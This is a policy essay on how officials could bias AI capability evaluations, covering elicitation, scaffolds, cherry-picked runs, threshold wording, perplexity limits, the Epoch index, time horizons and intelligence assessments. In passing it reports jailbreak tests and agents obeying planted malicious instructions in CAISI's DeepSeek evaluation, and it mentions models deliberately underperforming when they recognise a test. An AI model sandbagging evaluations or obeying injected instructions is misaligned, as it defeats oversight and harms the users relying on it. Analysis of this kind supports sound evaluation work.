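Testers can also help a model by telling it whether an answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models submit further answers added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. *SWE-Test* (2026), which measures how well models find software vulnerabilities, ran 60 trials of the Chinese model GLM-5.1 at each of three levels of reasoning effort. With feedback, its pass rate rose from 25 percent at low effort to 38 percent at high effort. Without feedback, it was 7 percent at low effort, 3 percent at medium and 18 percent at high. Hackers get feedback in real life, because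 a password either works or doesn't, but a novice with 50 candidate recipes for a pathogen does not. A biology test that supplies feedback will therefore exaggerate the danger.

Evaluators also choose the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and manages its work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested five models on questions that need tools such as web search. At the harder level, the models averaged 22 tool calls per attempt under one scaffold and 6.4 under another. Scaffolds can change measured safety as well as ability. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that models gave safe answers 75.9 percent of the time when researchers queried them directly, and 68.6 percent when a scaffold split each job into pieces and merged the results. Two other scaffolds changed the rate by less than a percentage point.

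A test may be unfair even if it treats every model identically. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared commercial scaffolds with METR's own. METR gave each model the same number of tokens with either kind of scaffold, but the researcher worried that the commercial ones might need more. In several runs, Claude Opus 4.5 wasted most of its attempt on a script that never printed its results. A biased tester could keep a favoured developer's score low by leaving a fault like that in place for its model and fixing it for other developers' models.

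The best guide to how much elicitation is reasonable is the kind of attacker the law is meant to stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety policy that ties the effort to the resources available to people who might misuse the model. It scores the policy 75 percent on this point and asks for more detail about those resources. If a statute specifies only "can break into," without describing the attacker, the Secretary can assume a teenager for one company and a foreign intelligence service for another.

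### Scoring and comparing

A model that completes 20 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack scores 63 percent if partial progress counts and zero if it doesn't. Scores also depend on which answer counts when a model gives several in one attempt. In their main results, McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was right, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, the models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

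A score also needs a point of comparison. If the comparison is with people, the tester decides how skilled they are and how long they have. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, by joelbkr, gives the example of PaperBench, which asks for replications of research papers. Human researchers scored about twice as high as the best AI agent, but they had four times as long. For biological weapons, the most informative comparison is uplift, the difference between what people achieve with the model and what similar people achieve without it. In November 2026 the US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published draft guidance on such studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.) NIST is taking comments until February 2027, so for now an official could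 choose a weak control group without departing from any settled American standard.

Comparison with another model is quicker, and it limits favouritism more directly. If the Secretary's report had to show how every leading developer's model performed on the same networks, the Secretary would need to explain suspending only one. Without that requirement, the Secretary might compare the target only with an older model, which would make the target look alarming.

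### Luck and small tests

Scores vary between runs even when every choice stays the same, so an official could manipulate the result by running the test ten times and reporting only one score. For the earlier model with a true score of 45, a single run falls short of 50 with probability 0.817, so the best of ten runs reaches the threshold with probability 1 − 0.817¹⁰, or about 87 percent. An official could also help a favoured developer by reporting the worst run. If the developer's model has a true score of 55, a single run falls below 50 about 13 percent of the time, and the worst of ten does so 76 percent of the time. Averaging all ten runs nearly eliminates the problem. The average for the model with a true score of 45 would reach 50 less than once in a thousand tries.

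Many real tests are small, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that the standard formula for a margin of error is unreliable on tests with fewer than a few hundred tasks. For example, if a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, as though success were impossible, but the data are compatible with a success rate of up to about 14 percent. An official can use the zero margin to clear a model, or the correct 14 percent figure to condemn it.

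Small tests are also poor at telling companies apart. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) estimates that two models must differ by at least about 4.4 points for a random sample of 100 questions from one large benchmark to detect the gap reliably, and by about 6.3 points for a sample of 50. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours were not statistically significant. If four companies score 49, 50, 51 and 52 on a small test, the Act exempts the first and exposes the others to suspension, even though the test can't reliably distinguish between them.

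### "Shown to be dangerous" and "cannot be ruled out"

A statute can deal with this uncertainty by requiring evidence that a model is dangerous, or by letting the government act unless the evidence shows that the model is safe. Suppose the Act demanded 95 percent confidence either way. Under the first rule, the institute would need a result of at least 59 on its 100 networks to show that a model's true score is above 50. Under the second, the government could act on any result of 42 or more, because that would not rule out a true score of 50.

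The second wording also rewards a poor test. If the institute used only 20 networks, it would need 15 successes (75 percent) to show that the model was over the threshold, but only 6 (30 percent) to leave the matter open. A model that really breaks into 40 percent of networks has about a 62 percent chance of being cleared by the 100-network test, but only a 13 percent chance with 20 networks. An official who skimps on testing therefore makes the finding harder to get under the first wording but easier under the second, without anyone having to make a false statement.

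AI developers have applied the second standard to themselves. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated its "ASL-3" protections, a set of stronger defences against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold that requires these protections, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. OpenAI took a similar approach in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm.

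Safety researchers have good reasons to defend this standard. Tests mostly err by making a model look safer than it is, since testers can easily try too little but can hardly get a model to do something it can't do. Models may also underperform on purpose when they recognise a test. Davidson and colleagues add that people will keep finding ways to improve a model after its release, and suggest acting at a capability level somewhat below the dangerous one. To illustrate how hard it has become to show that a model lacks a capability, Painter describes METR's attempt to write AI research tasks that would take a human expert eight hours. By early 2025, models already did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. If the danger is an epidemic, conclusive proof might come only after somebody has caused one. Raman and colleagues therefore argue for thresholds that are "good, not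 perfect".

These arguments are strong when the developer makes the decision, because it bears the losses from its own caution and has no reason to exaggerate the danger. An official who suspends a competitor's or critic's model bears little of the loss. The developer also cannot easily rebut the official's finding, since nobody can prove that a model would fail at a dangerous task under every possible prompt and scaffold. If the developer has publicly said it cannot rule out danger, the official can quote that statement against it, which may discourage other developers from being as candid.

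The wording of a threshold can depend on the power it triggers. "Cannot be ruled out" is a sensible standard for requiring tighter security or another month of tests, which a developer can survive if the suspicion proves groundless. For a long suspension, a legislature could let the government act on that standard for a few weeks, then require it to show the danger with a larger test. An official acting on a pretext could still impose the suspension for those few weeks, which may include a rival's product launch.

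### The DeepSeek evaluations

A dispute over an American government evaluation shows how much framing can add to real results. DeepSeek is a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's announcement of the results was titled *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

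On software engineering and hacking tasks, the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey planted malicious instructions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

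In *The demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called CAISI's report a "hit piece". He pointed out that it contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data, and argued that, in his opinion, its purpose was to control the market. The lack of such evidence matters because most readers would take a warning about "dangerous" foreign AI to mean spying or sabotage, whereas CAISI found that other people can easily trick the models.

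In CAISI's defence, that is a serious weakness for any business that gives an AI agent access to its email. The figures are also specific, and others can check them because the models are free to download. CAISI tested downloaded copies instead of DeepSeek's own online service, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). These copies lack any filters that the service adds, which could make DeepSeek look worse, but many businesses run such copies themselves.

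The choices that most favoured Lutnick's message came before and after the testing. Before testing began, the administration had directed CAISI in its AI Action Plan to evaluate Chinese models. The claim that DeepSeek's models cost more to use rested on a comparison with one American model, which did similar work for 35 percent less on average. These choices are modest compared with inventing a score, and none would require the testers to be dishonest.

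CAISI's next DeepSeek report, in May 2026, was more careful. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, used the settings that DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check for errors in its setup. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, whereas by DeepSeek's own figures, it was level with models about two months old. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's model was cheaper than the comparison model on five of seven benchmarks, even though this didn't fit its earlier message.

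The scores show how much still depends on the tasks:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Capture-the-flag hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

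DeepSeek's model scores almost the same as Anthropic's on the first test, but less than half as high as GPT-5.5 on the last. The hacking score would matter most for a trigger like the one in the Network Safety Act, but it is also the least directly measured, because CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on only some of the 285 challenges and statistically estimated its results on the rest. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on the bug-fixing benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets.

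The centre's independence has since become less certain. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites two former officials who said the administration had asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. The centre, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent director, and Congress had been asking since August why it no longer published reports on how safely certain systems performed. Critics worry the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others think the connection could bring it more influence and money. The centre has not stopped publishing entirely, since NIST lists an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released that August. If a government publishes its tests of foreign models and withholds those of domestic ones, the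 public gets a distorted comparison even if every published number is accurate.

### Making selective testing harder

The simplest protection is to fix the method before testing, as CAISI did in 2026. If the institute publishes its tasks, token limits, number of attempts and scoring rule in January for every model it will test that year, the Secretary can't adjust them after seeing a company's score. But someone who already knows that one developer is strong at hacking and weak at biology can still write a plan that catches that developer. A fixed plan also becomes outdated. AISI found that newer models gain more from large token budgets, so a limit that was adequate in January may understate the capabilities of a model released in November. Reporting performance across a range of budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend, would expose a conveniently chosen limit, provided that the statute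 specifies which budget counts.

Publishing a method doesn't prove that the testers followed it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". CAISI's later assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, has an appendix on the evaluation setup, which helps an outsider repeat the test but doesn't show how many runs took place.

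Full logs would show this. They would also prevent the best-of-ten trick if the institute had to record every run, including abandoned ones. Their value depends on who else has a record. If the institute tests a model through the developer's servers, the developer can count the requests and reveal that there were ten runs. If the institute has its own copy of the model, it could run nine tests without recording them. Requiring it to register each run in advance with a court or auditor would make that harder, though it could still practise secretly before registering. Logs of a biology test may also contain instructions too dangerous to publish, in which case only people with clearance could read them.

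A second team could repeat the test. If the official's 50 was a lucky result from a model with a true score of 45, an honest rerun has only an 18 percent chance of reaching the threshold again. But a team that copies a flawed method will repeat its errors, so the team needs to be independent of the official and free to question the tasks and the elicitation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the government's new classified benchmark for hacking ability, discussed later, because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, but they do depend on the government, and federal agencies would still make the final decision.

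Foreign governments could supply an evaluation team that the official does not fund. The American and British institutes have tested models jointly, and NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* describes shared practices from a network that includes government bodies from Japan, Kenya and the European Union. A developer might reasonably object to giving another government a copy of its best model without safeguards. Any rerun also takes time, and a suspended developer loses customers while it waits.

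Developers can train their models on published tests, a separate problem that hidden tasks address. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST has built a platform that grades models on data available nowhere else. Secrecy makes a score harder for developers to inflate or suppress, but it also prevents them from showing that the tasks were unfair. Taylor, who set up CAISI, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) for safety benchmarks that are public and interpretable. Secrecy and openness are partly compatible. Before testing begins, the institute could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its tasks, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed them, and then release the tasks after it stopped using them. An outsider could then confirm that the institute had not swapped in easier networks for one company. For tasks too dangerous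 to release, a court-appointed expert would have to make that check in private.

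## Single scores of general capability

An official who tests a model for one danger has to choose tasks, tools and a scoring rule. A score for general ability seems to leave fewer choices, because researchers already compute such scores by published methods. Training compute has also become a worse guide to ability. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that led the field, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The main alternatives to compute are perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text; the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks; and METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task a model can handle.

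### Perplexity

A language model reads text one token at a time and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th token. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.91. Their average is 2.30, and exp(2.30) is 10, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often report the average itself, in units called nats. This average is the log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

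Perplexity depends on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, and developers use different ones. Suppose a model averages 1.8 nats per token on some text, a perplexity of 6.0. A second model has the same total loss on it, but its tokeniser produces 20 percent more tokens, so its average is 1.8 ÷ 1.2 = 1.5 nats, a perplexity of 4.5. A statute that let the Secretary suspend any model with a perplexity below 5 would cover the second model but not the first, though both predict the text equally well.

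Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text removes this problem, because the tokeniser doesn't affect the byte count. If a 4,000-byte text has 1,000 tokens under the first tokeniser and 1,200 under the second, the total loss is still 1,800 nats, or about 2,600 bits, either way, so both models score 0.65 bits per byte. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that the total in bits is also the least space someone with the model would need to store the text and recover it exactly.

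A model's score still depends on the text used to measure it. Suppose a model scores 0.80 bits per byte on news, 0.70 on scientific papers and 0.45 on computer code, and the Secretary may suspend models below 0.60. The Secretary could suspend this model if the test used only code, but not if it used the average of the three, 0.65. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, computed tokeniser-independent perplexity for the base models behind 19 publicly downloadable reasoning models. Results on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix agreed closely, but those on individual datasets agreed less well. A statute that requires a broad mix therefore leaves an official less room to manipulate the result than one that lets the official pick a single source.

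Once the text and the model are fixed, the calculation involves almost no chance, so an official can't run it ten times and keep the best result, as they could with the hacking test. The remaining error comes from the sample of text, which may be too small or unrepresentative.

### The OpenAI proposal and Anthropic's reply

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed slowing AI development by having developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity sums up broad ability in one number, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so it is useful as an early warning.

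Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures. According to Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), these cover 13 models and were measured on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI admits the set is small and suggests the figures may not correct for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Nobody outside OpenAI can settle the tokeniser question without the private code and the models.

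Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The reply called loss an excellent research tool but described three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most basic is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. The figures below, which 机器之心 took from the exchange, compare OpenAI models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

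| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's own data show the same gap between loss and capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

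Kaplan also argued that developers could easily manipulate the measure. They could change how they reduce the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) at the end of pre-training, or train for a goal other than predicting the next token. Either could make the loss look worse without weakening the product. Developers would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers don't pay for low loss. To lower a broad capability score, they would have to sell a worse product or lie. The third drawback is that a limit on pre-training would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier.

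In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of gaming. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, but could still be extremely capable. They still support the proposal because they expect auditors to notice blatant tricks and the companies to improve the standard over time.

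### What an official could do with perplexity

All these tricks raise the measured loss, which helps a developer stay above a limit. An official who wants to suspend the developer needs a lower figure, and most of the tricks don't help with that. The official can't change the probabilities that a finished model gives to a fixed text, but can choose the text, count loss per token where that lowers the developer's figure, and set the limit just above the developer's known loss.

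Rules against gaming give the official another way to manipulate the threshold. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the developer's training methods and perhaps train the model further, to reveal ability that the developer has hidden. They admit that what counts as gaming may be unclear. If the Secretary may correct a reported loss for suspected gaming, the Secretary could move a developer's score to the wrong side of the limit even if the developer had changed its tokeniser for ordinary engineering reasons.

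An official could also compare figures that were measured differently. Anthropic's strongest internal model had a loss of 0.225 in November and OpenAI's had 0.732, so a chart with both would make Anthropic appear far ahead. But *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company uses its own text and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Specialists would spot the mistake at once, though a minister's audience might not. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

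An invented score is harder to expose. Leading American developers don't publish their base models, the versions before later training, so only they and the people they give access to can repeat the calculation. A developer can contradict a false figure, but outsiders can't tell which side is right. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Those evaluators could act as witnesses.

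### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures finished models, including the effects of reinforcement learning. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, set out the method, which gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (C − D)))

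For example, a model with a capability of 160 would score 73 percent on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, and 27 percent on one with a difficulty of 170. In practice the researchers know only the scores, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit those scores. The original study combined results from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Models don't all need to take the same tests, just as chess players can have comparable ratings without having played the same opponents.

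This makes the index hard to move by falsifying one result. If only the first benchmark counted, raising the score on it from 73 to 80 percent would raise the model's estimated capability by about four points. If 40 equally informative benchmarks count, the same change raises the index by only about a tenth of a point. The code and Epoch AI's benchmark data are public, so anyone can repeat the fit and find the altered score.

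The index is less precise for models near the top of the scale. With a slope of 0.1, a rise from 50 to 51 percent on a benchmark implies a capability gain of 0.4 points, but a rise from 97 to 98 percent implies more than 4. Epoch AI put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. An official could cite the upper end to argue that the model "may" have reached 158, the same problem that arises with "cannot be ruled out".

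Officials can also choose among versions of an index. Anthropic's internal version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, as the online reference page *Epoch AI* explains. It gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4, but Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that comparisons in September put Anthropic's model ahead, 66 to 61, on a well-known independent index. Those scores came from an outdated version, and the current one gave both models 53. A threshold of 60 would have applied to both companies under the old version and neither under the new one.

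### Time horizons

METR's time horizon has a unit that non-specialists can understand. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. METR then fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer, and reports the task length at which the curve falls to 50 percent (AISI used 80 percent). A horizon of eight hours means that the model has a predicted success rate of 50 percent on tasks that take skilled people eight hours. It doesn't mean that the model works for eight hours, or that it can do everything a person does in a day.

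The reported horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. If *h* is the 50 percent horizon, a simple version of the curve gives a success rate of 1 / (1 + t/h) on tasks of length *t*. A model with a 50 percent horizon of eight hours has an 80 percent horizon of only two hours, and an official could quote either. AISI found that changing the token limit can shift the result several-fold again.

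The statistical error is also large, because few tasks are long enough to test the best models and the time people take on tasks varies. In late 2025 METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at just under five hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty. Outsiders can recompute the curve from published results, but to repeat the measurements they would have to pay skilled people to spend days on the tasks, and METR keeps some of the tasks private. A false horizon would therefore be harder to expose than a false score on the Epoch index.

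### Choosing the measure can choose the company

When leading models are close, different measures put different companies ahead. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the Epoch index, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on a version limited to software engineering. With a threshold of 165, the general index would expose only OpenAI to suspension, and the software version would expose only Anthropic. A legislature would have a good reason to prefer the software version if it worried about hacking, or the general index if it worried about dangers it couldn't foresee.

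A third measure put the same two models level. Epoch AI also tests models on work that its own staff do, such as planning research and designing charts. Staff mark each result by hand against a list of requirements, and the score is the share that the model meets, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain. In October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both averaged 65 percent.| Measure, autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
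|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 166 | 164 |
| Epoch index, software engineering only | 164 | 167 |
| Epoch's hand-graded work | 65% | 65% |

The hand-graded test leaves room for graders' judgment, and a high score doesn't mean that a model can do the job. Hong and colleagues count a score of 65 percent as a failed task, because someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

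An overall ranking can also hide a weakness in one field. That same month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a new benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including cybersecurity and biology, but called it bad at software engineering. Without changing any results, an official could cite the overall ranking to single out OpenAI, or the weakness in software engineering to spare it.

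Different measures also show different rates of progress, which matters if a trigger depends on a "sudden leap". OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before, but its scores on the Epoch index have not sped up to match. An official who wanted to declare an emergency could cite only the log-perplexity results.

### From general ability to a specific danger

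Of these scores, the public Epoch index is the hardest to falsify, because outsiders can repeat the calculation and test released models. It is also harder to stretch than a single danger test, as long as the statute fixes the version and the list of benchmarks. But a high general score doesn't show what harm a model could do. If the Secretary may suspend any model that scores above 170, then, as with a compute threshold, the Secretary could correctly find that a model is over the limit even though it poses no particular danger.

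General ability is still some evidence of danger. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that models have got better at cybersecurity, reasoning and mathematics as pretraining loss has improved. An official could therefore argue in good faith that a model scoring well above all its predecessors is probably better at hacking too. The argument is much weaker for models a few points apart, because the lower-scoring model may be the better one in a particular field. It also leaves out safeguards, and two models with the same score may differ greatly in how readily they help an attacker.

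The link between score and ability can also change over time. Developers kept improving the later stages of training, so among the models Ivanov studied, those with the same perplexity gained 6.9 points a year on the Epoch index, about half the rate of the best downloadable models. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models. If it does, a perplexity limit that a legislature set to match a dangerous level of ability in 2026 would allow more capable models in 2027. Someone would have to revise the limit and use evidence other than the score to decide what the new number implied about hacking or biological weapons.

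## Expert panels and intelligence assessments

Governments usually ask intelligence analysts or a panel of experts to judge what a score implies for national security. Analysts and experts can weigh things that no test covers, such as who is likely to attack and how well the targets can defend themselves. But outsiders can't rerun a judgment as they can a test, and an official can influence the analysts or experts, misreport their conclusion or ignore it.

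### How an assessment is made

An American intelligence assessment usually starts with a policymaker's question, such as whether an AI model could help a criminal gang shut down a power grid. Analysts collect informants' reports, intercepted messages, satellite images and, in this case, the model's test results. They judge how reliable each item is, draft an answer and send it to other agencies, which can record dissents. The final text opens with a short list of key judgments because few decision-makers read much further.

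Analysts express uncertainty with both a probability and a level of confidence. Under the US agencies' common standards, "likely" means a 55 to 80 percent chance and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. Confidence reflects how good the sources are. If analysts judge with low confidence that a model could likely shut down the grid, they are making a best guess from thin evidence. A Secretary could quote them accurately but make the case sound much stronger by announcing only that "our intelligence agencies judge that the model could likely shut down the grid."

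Pressure can enter at every stage:

| Stage | What an official can do | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing | Choose people who already agree | Their earlier statements |
| Asking | Ask whether a model "could" help attackers, and not how much it adds | The written request |
| Drafting | Press for a rewrite | Emails and earlier drafts |
| Publishing | Leave out dissents and confidence levels | The full version |
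| Afterwards | Dismiss the authors | The dismissals themselves |

Most of the evidence in the right-hand column is in government files. If an official changes a test score from 45 to 50, the new score won't match the test log. But changing "roughly even" to "likely" in an assessment takes one edit, and an expert could often defend either wording.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In September 2002, US senators asked for an intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons before they voted on war. Intelligence agencies wrote it in under three weeks and judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

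Much of the nuclear argument concerned aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge specialists, thought they were probably for ordinary rockets, and the State Department's analysts agreed. The classified estimate recorded these dissents, but the public version mentioned only that "some" specialists disagreed, without identifying them. It also turned opinions into statements of fact by dropping phrases such as "we judge".

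The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2004 that most of the major judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. The committee blamed a shared assumption that Iraq had these weapons, and found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their conclusions. Three Democratic members disputed the finding about pressure, citing the CIA's ombudsman, who had told the committee that the administration's "hammering" on Iraq was harder than any he had seen in 32 years at the agency.

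In 2005 a presidential commission also found that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. It said they had relied on an informant code-named Curveball, who had invented a story about mobile germ-weapon laboratories. The analysts it interviewed said that political pressure had not changed their judgments, but the commission found that they had worked in an environment that "did not encourage skepticism about the conventional wisdom". The commission had no authority to examine how policymakers had used the intelligence.

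In a 2008 report on that question, the Senate committee found that many of the administration's statements about Iraq's weapons had matched the intelligence, which was itself wrong. The intelligence did not support statements suggesting that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners. Much of the false case for war therefore came from analysts' errors. Officials' misuse of the intelligence accounts for a smaller part, which those errors made easier to believe.

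An official who wants to suspend an AI developer could benefit from the same kind of error without causing it. If most analysts already assume that the newest models are dangerous, the official could get that conclusion just by asking them for a quick answer.

### The 2025 memo on a Venezuelan gang

In the second case, the analysts resisted. The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets a president detain and deport citizens of a hostile country during a declared war, or when a foreign nation or government carries out or threatens an "invasion or predatory incursion". In March 2025, President Trump invoked it against members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. A gang isn't a government, so he asserted in the proclamation that Tren de Aragua was acting in part at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's regime.

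US intelligence agencies had already concluded in February that Maduro did not control the gang. When that became public, an aide to Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, asked analysts to reconsider. According to emails the press later obtained, the aide wanted some rewriting so that nobody could use the document against Gabbard or the president. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for all the agencies, kept the main conclusion. In its memo of 7 April, the council judged that the regime "is not directing TDA movement to and operations in the United States". FBI analysts partly dissented because they thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members to migrate.

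The Freedom of the Press Foundation obtained the memo through a records request, and it became public in early May. About a week later, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Gabbard's office described the dismissals as ending the "politicization" of intelligence. Whatever the motive, the next analysts whose findings contradict a president will know about the dismissals.

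The memo didn't stop the policy. In March the government had flown more than 130 men to a prison in El Salvador under the Act, and they stayed there until July. On 1 May a federal judge in Texas ruled that the president had exceeded his powers under the Act. The judge thought that courts could not question the proclamation's factual claims, but held that even if those claims were true, they did not describe an invasion or incursion. The government appealed.

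The two cases call for different remedies:

| | Iraq, 2002 | Venezuela, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' conclusion | Supported the officials, and was wrong | Contradicted the officials |
| Main failure | Weak sources and shared assumptions | Officials asserted what their analysts had rejected |
| What might have helped | Outside review, and publishing who dissented | A rule that the finding must rest on the assessment |

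The last remedy is easy to write into a trigger. If the Network Safety Act required the analysts' written agreement, the Secretary could not ignore them. But the Secretary would then have more reason to replace them, so the Act would also need to protect their jobs.

### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, a US order from June 2026, combines a capability test with a judgment made inside an intelligence agency. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models are "covered frontier models" (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

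| Part | Under the order |
|---|---|
| Measure | Hacking ability on a classified benchmark |
| Threshold | Classified |
| Finder | The NSA director, after consulting other officials |
| Record | None specified; officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate" |
| Power | Up to 30 days' access before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, if the developer agrees |

The order expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licences or permits for releasing a model. It also creates no rights that developers could enforce in court, though they could still try to sue under other laws. Conner nevertheless calls the arrangement "de facto" licensing. Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used separate powers to make Anthropic withdraw two models, which gives other developers reason to question how voluntary a request is.

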